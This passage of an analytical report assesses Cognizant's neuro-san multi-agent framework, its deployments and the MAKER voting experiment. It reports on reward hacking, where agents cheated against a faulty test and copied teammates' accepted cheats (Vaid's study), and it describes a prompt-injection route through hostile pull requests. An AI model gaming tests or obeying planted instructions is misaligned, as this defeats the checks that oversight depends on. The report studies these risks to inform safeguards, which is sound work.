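- It looks up source code and reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, when it needs to.
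- It reports important changes and obstacles to the team, and sends regular update emails to engineering leaders.

The tutorial describes no action that a person must approve. Its safeguards limit what the network can reach. For example, the tool for reading pull requests only works with public repositories on an approved list and fetches a limited amount of each change. The authors also recommend building the network one step at a time, and testing and launching it before adding more responsibilities. Hodjat advises the same gradual rollout.

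Most of this is low-risk, and requiring a person to approve every look at a ticket would defeat the purpose of automating the work. Letting the network send emails without approval is more debatable. If it wrongly tells the head of engineering that a team is behind schedule, the team may have to spend a day correcting that impression. The network could also report trivial changes, because the instruction to report only important ones is just part of the prompt.

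Pull requests carry a less obvious risk because outsiders can usually open one on a public repository. The approved list limits which repositories the network reads, but not who has written in them. A stranger could hide instructions to the agent in a proposed change, and the same network can send email and Slack messages. A cautious builder would use code to restrict who can receive those messages and require human approval before giving the network the power to merge code or close tickets.

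### Can agents check other agents?

Hodjat told HFS Research that agents can check one another's work without interfering with it. Two recent sets of findings are relevant to this idea, though neither came from tests of neuro-san.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong and always rejected correct code, so they could pass only by cheating. He instructed them not to write code that gave the tests special treatment, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.

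When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In an experiment relevant to safeguard agents, Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer used the same model as the workers but approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat also cheated, although the file marked it as rejected in almost every case.

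The reviewer could recognise cheating, but rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. This favours Hodjat's 2024 design over checking without interference. A safeguard agent that withholds its go-ahead prevents the bad action from taking effect, whereas an observer that only records the action leaves it for other agents to find. Hiding rejected work from the other agents would probably help too, but Vaid did not test this.

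The findings also support Hodjat's advice to clear an agent's context between requests. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated. Neuro-san's agents have separate conversations, which may give them some protection, but they can still read one another's work in a shared document or code repository.

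Warnings worked well if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file didn't say whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat. If the file said that it had, 82% cheated. The system had accepted the cheat because it passed the faulty test. Deterministic code reliably enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong.

It is uncertain how far this applies to an HR or purchasing network. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than an OpenAI one.

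Agents can also mislead each other without breaking any rules. Outshift, a unit of Cisco that develops new technology, ran an experiment with ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports on Push to Rework Computing and Networks* (2026), every session included at least one false consensus, in which agents misread each other and agreed without verifying anything. Accuracy was 98% in sessions with one such failure, 81% with two and 16% with three. In 75% of debates between agents, they agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

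Outshift's head, Vijoy Pandey, gave a similar account on SuperDataScience's podcast *Connection Is Not Cognition*. His team examined sessions from its own systems and from public records, and found what he calls a cognitive failure in every one. These figures need some caution because the ChatDev numbers come from sponsored content that omits the number of sessions and the difficulty of the debate questions, and Outshift offers its own tools for finding such failures. The 98% also suggests that a single false consensus usually does little damage, so "every session" sounds worse than it is. The steep fall after the second failure is more worrying for companies that want to link many agents.

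Hodjat comes closest to addressing this in an interview with Tahawultech, *Multi-Agent AI lay foundation for AGI-ready enterprises, says Cognizant CAIO*, although he was talking about reliability in general. He recommends "agents monitoring agents" as redundancy, and compares the error correction in his lab's MAKER system to the methods that made telecommunications reliable. He also wants humans to take responsibility for consequential decisions.

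The comparison with telecommunications works best if the agents make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three agents is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together only 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote removes most of the mistakes. If the second and third agents copy the first, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, and the company has paid for two extra agents without gaining any reliability. Both Vaid's and Outshift's agents were far from independent, since Vaid's copied each other's cheats and Outshift's talked each other into wrong answers.

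A builder can reduce this problem by giving the checking agents different sources and having them answer before they see one another's conclusions. Neuro-san also makes it easy to run the checker on another supplier's model, which should help. But a checker that reads the same out-of-date baggage policy as the first agent will still approve the wrong fee.

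## What evidence is there that the approach works, and how was it received?

The main evidence from real office work comes from Cognizant's intranet, OneCognizant, where employees can ask a network of agents about HR, IT and other company services. Hodjat's lab also ran a controlled experiment in which LLM agents solved a puzzle in more than a million steps without a mistake.

### The intranet

Cognizant says that the intranet serves 350,000 employees and has more than 250 agents, which have performed over 10 million actions. It also says that support tickets have fallen by 50%. (Elsewhere on the same page it mentions "more than 200" agent capabilities, so the count may depend on what one calls an agent.)

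Microsoft's *Inspiring Progress through AI-First Transformation*, an undated page about its partner Cognizant, puts the number of agents in the intranet at 80. The network may have grown since then, or the two companies may count differently. Either number is large compared with those HFS Research gives for the most mature deployments at companies that run five or more agents, which typically have about a dozen agents and sometimes 20.

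Ten million actions is only about 29 per employee, and Cognizant doesn't say what period that covers or what counts as an action. The airline network in its demonstration needed two handoffs and a document search to answer one question about baggage. If each of those counts as an action, the total could be as low as ten questions per employee. Microsoft reports that over 70% of staff actively use OneCognizant and that it has 20 million "launches" a month, but those figures cover the whole intranet, with its 500 applications, and people may open it without using an agent.

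The fall in tickets would matter most to another company, but it is also the hardest figure to interpret. Cognizant gives no starting number or dates. Employees may file fewer tickets because the agents solve their problems, because they gave up, or because requests that used to open tickets now go to an agent and aren't counted. Cognizant also publishes no error rate, so if an employee believed a wrong answer about parental leave, the exchange would look like a success. No outsider seems to have audited the figures.

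I still think the intranet is good evidence that neuro-san can run a large network for a long time. But the figures don't show whether its answers are right, or whether a single well-equipped agent would have done as well.

### Other deployments

Cognizant also uses agents to answer requests for proposals, the documents in which potential clients describe a job and invite bids. In *Meet Babak, one of agentic's original inventors*, an interview on the Horses for Sources blog, Hodjat says that the system breaks down the request, finds similar past work, assembles a team of people and drafts responses. He says that throughput and accuracy have increased, and that people complain when the system is down. He gives no numbers, but the complaints are a fairly good sign that people use the system.

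There is much less evidence about outside customers. CRN named the Australian telecommunications company Telstra as a commercial client in May 2025, but did not report what Telstra had built, how many people used it or whether it was still a trial.

### A million steps without an error

In November 2025 nine researchers, including Elliot Meyerson, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. It describes a system called MAKER, which they tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a temporary stop. A larger disk may never go on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, and 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

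Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) recounts an earlier finding by Apple researchers that leading reasoning models failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle beyond about eight disks. The eight-disk version takes only 255 moves.

MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent. The agent's prompt contains the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returns one move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next agent.

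Several agents attempt each move, and the system accepts the first answer to get three votes more than any other. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often come from faulty reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that had lost track of the top disk kept contradicting itself until it reached its length limit.

The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage. They had estimated from a sample of moves that it would get 0.22% wrong and that the full run would cost about $3,500. The paper doesn't give the final cost. A reasoning model, o3-mini, made slightly fewer errors but would have cost about $9,400. The system then solved the whole puzzle correctly, although one difficult move needed 18 rounds of voting.

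### Why small errors ruin long tasks, and how voting helps

An error rate of 0.22% per move matters little over ten moves, but the chance of getting every move right falls to a half after about 315. Over the full puzzle, the model would make around 2,300 mistakes, and a single one is enough to ruin the solution.

Voting changes this because a wrong answer now has to win a race. Let *p* be the chance that one agent gets a move right, *k* the lead an answer needs and *s* the number of moves. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the paper's formula for single-move agents gives:

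Chance of a perfect run = 1 / (1 + r^k)^s, where r = (1 − p) / p

The factor r^k comes from comparing any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with the sequence in which every right vote becomes wrong and every wrong vote becomes right, so that the wrong answer wins. The winner always finishes exactly *k* votes ahead, so the second sequence is r^k times as likely as the first, however many votes were cast. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of choosing the wrong move from 0.22%, or 1 in 455, to about 1 in 93 million.

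The formula gives these chances of a perfect run at that error rate:

| Moves in the task | No voting | Lead of two votes | Lead of three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 99.95% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 99.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,048,575 | Practically zero | 0.6% | 98.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move. The lead depends more on the model's error rate. In the paper's estimates, a model wrong 18% of the time needed a lead of 12, and one wrong 36% of the time needed 29. If a model is wrong more than half the time, voting makes the results worse.

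The approach assumes that the agents' mistakes are mostly independent. The researchers tested this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves. Its error rate implies about 22 mistakes per run, but it never got the same move wrong twice.

### What does this show about granularization?

MAKER is an extreme case of granularization, Hodjat's advice to split an overloaded agent into several with smaller jobs. But the "no voting" column in the table also describes a task split into single moves, so splitting alone wasn't enough to solve the puzzle. Splitting made voting practical, because agents that each do one small thing will often give identical answers, which the system can count.

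The result also doesn't show that smaller jobs are always better. By the paper's cost formula, giving each agent ten moves would raise the expected cost by only about 2%, if the error rate per move stayed the same. Giving each agent 10,000 moves would multiply the cost by billions, because two long answers would almost never match. So the result supports making jobs small enough to check, but a company may not gain much by making them even smaller.

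MAKER's agents also have little in common with those in a typical neuro-san network. They all use the same model and nearly the same prompt, and none of them has to decide whether a request belongs to HR or payroll. The experiment therefore didn't test how AAOSA routes requests.

The million-step run does not appear to have used neuro-san either. The researchers describe its prompts, Python code and calls to OpenAI's service without mentioning the framework. The closest link is a smaller experiment in the same paper, whose code the lab keeps in a repository called neuro-san-benchmarking. In that experiment, agents split up multiplication problems themselves and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is closer to what a business would need because the agents weren't given a strategy, although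 multiplication, unlike many business problems, has one right answer.

Office tasks often lack a single, clear answer. An expenses policy may not say whether an employee can claim for a hotel breakfast when the conference also provided one, and five agents that read the same vague sentence may all misread it in the same way. Two good replies to an angry customer will rarely match word for word, so the system can't simply count identical answers as votes. In the puzzle, the researchers also knew every correct move in advance, which let them measure the error rate and choose the number of votes. A company would first have to pay people to label a sample of its own cases.

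The method should carry over best to narrow steps with a definite answer, such as finding the total on an invoice or choosing an account code. Cognizant hopes for more, with millions of small agents working in hospitals, factories and governments as part of systems that "simply do not fail", but results on one puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, are not much support for that. Cognizant also says that no single agent can achieve the result, which is true of the models it compared when they had to write out every move. However, LLMs can write a short program that solves the puzzle perfectly.

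### When voting fails

The most useful outside test comes from Pushkin and Abbé, of the Swiss institute EPFL and Apple, in *LEAD* (2026). They call MAKER a major breakthrough on the Towers of Hanoi, but show that single steps and voting do much worse on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In that puzzle, a row of red checkers and a row of blue checkers must swap places by sliding and jumping along a line, which takes 168 moves with 12 checkers on each side.

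With 11 checkers a side, voting raised the share of runs in which OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle from 14% to 76%. With 12, voting raised it only from zero to 16%, although the puzzle was thousands of times shorter than MAKER's.

The reason is that the errors weren't spread evenly. The model got most moves right almost every time, but a few wrong more than half the time. If a model is right 40% of the time on a move, requiring a three-vote lead picks the right answer in only 23% of cases, and requiring a ten-vote lead does so in under 2%. MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious answers might have caught some of these mistakes, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't include it and doubt it would help when a model is confidently wrong.

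Their own method, LEAD, has the model look several moves ahead when its votes disagree, and combines predictions made from neighbouring positions. It solved 56% of the puzzles with 12 checkers, using more than four times as many tokens as voting alone. A little more context helped the model make moves that it kept getting wrong in isolation. In some of the harder puzzles, GPT-5.2 also did better when it could make several moves at a time than when it was limited to one.

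Two of their findings support features that neuro-san already has. Different models failed on largely different moves, which is a reason to mix models from different suppliers. The typical mistake was to lose or add a checker in a long row of the same colour, and Fink would give that kind of counting to a coded tool.

### Do several agents beat one?

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tested a task closer to office work, reconciling a ledger. They treat the choice between one agent and several as a trade-off. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while a group loses information each time one agent writes a summary for the next.

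They measured both effects and predicted that splitting the work would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. They then ran the task with 20, 50 and 100 transactions, giving each agent in the split system five. The split system did better than the single agent every time, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction. This supports Hodjat's view that long jobs overload an agent, although they tested only one task with one model, and no jobs short enough for the single agent to do better.

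Other results are mixed. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues that compared six frameworks for automatically designing groups of agents with the much simpler method of asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The simpler method almost always did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But when experts divided the work among agents for a task with a lot of context, GPT-5's score rose from 57 to 96.5. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents helped with some kinds of task but cut performance by up to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last.

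If the same is true of neuro-san's Agent Network Designer, the networks it generates probably won't be much use to a company until someone who knows the work revises them.

### How did people receive it?

The trade press mostly repeated what Cognizant said. CRN's article on the release of neuro-san consists largely of quotations from Hodjat and quotes no customer or competitor.

Analysts at HFS were enthusiastic, but they aren't independent of Cognizant. Cognizant quoted HFS's chief executive in its launch release. HFS published its 2026 field guide to multi-agent systems "in association with Cognizant", and Hodjat spoke of "doing the research together". In an interview with Hodjat on its blog, Horses for Sources, HFS says he has "agentic AI cred in spades" and calls agentic systems "proven", using the system for answering requests for proposals as its main example.

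The field guide contains some unflattering findings. According to HFS Research, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread from agent to agent, and gaps in the audit trail each came up in about one in five cases. The guide's main conclusion is that companies fail more often because of poor systems and organisation than because of weak models. That may be true, but Cognizant has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells help with both.

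MAKER seems to have drawn a livelier response from developers than neuro-san's launch did. The thread *Solving a million-step LLM task with zero errors* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, got 222 points. Some commenters loved the paper's opening graph, which shows MAKER far above models that all appear to score zero, but one called it "a striking example of how not to present data".

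The more serious doubts were about whether the method works outside puzzles. One Hacker News commenter described splitting a job into parts A, B and C, each of which a fresh agent divides further. The agent that plans C doesn't know what happened in A, so its instructions may not fit. Another commenter pointed out that voting corrects random errors but not systematic ones, and Pushkin and Abbé later demonstrated this.

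Academic researchers have taken the idea seriously. Pushkin and Abbé reuse MAKER's voting rule inside LEAD. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats MAKER as an example of a structure that its mathematical analysis supports, though it notes that random voting works differently from the strict checks in its model. These papers discuss MAKER, so they offer a buyer little evidence about neuro-san.

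### Adoption and rivals

In early 2026, neuro-san still had a small following and was a long way from the "de facto standard" that Hodjat wanted it to become. On 26 February, Cognizant's neuro-san-studio repository had 337 stars, which are roughly bookmarks on the software site GitHub. About a sixth of them had come in the previous 30 days. The project was active, with 43 pull requests and 47 issues in the same period. The ag2 framework, which grew out of Microsoft's AutoGen, had about 4,000 stars. Stars measure attention better than use, and neuro-san's are for the studio, not the core framework, which companies can run without visiting GitHub.

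Cognizant's comparison of neuro-san with its rivals is a sales document, and the marks are Cognizant's own:

| Framework | Full marks | Partial marks | Features missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuro-san | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Google ADK | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| PydanticAI | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Agno | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CrewAI | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LangGraph | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The six features are adaptive communication, networks defined by configuration files, private data handling, dynamic creation of networks, testing, and logging. Cognizant doesn't explain how it awarded the marks, and it leaves out accuracy, speed, cost and ready-made human approval. LangGraph's score of zero reflects the choice of features more than the quality of LangGraph, which Hodjat himself named to CRN as an alternative.

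No well-known independent benchmark includes neuro-san. A company choosing between frameworks would learn more by building the same small network in two of them, plus a single-agent version, and comparing errors and costs on a few hundred of its own requests.
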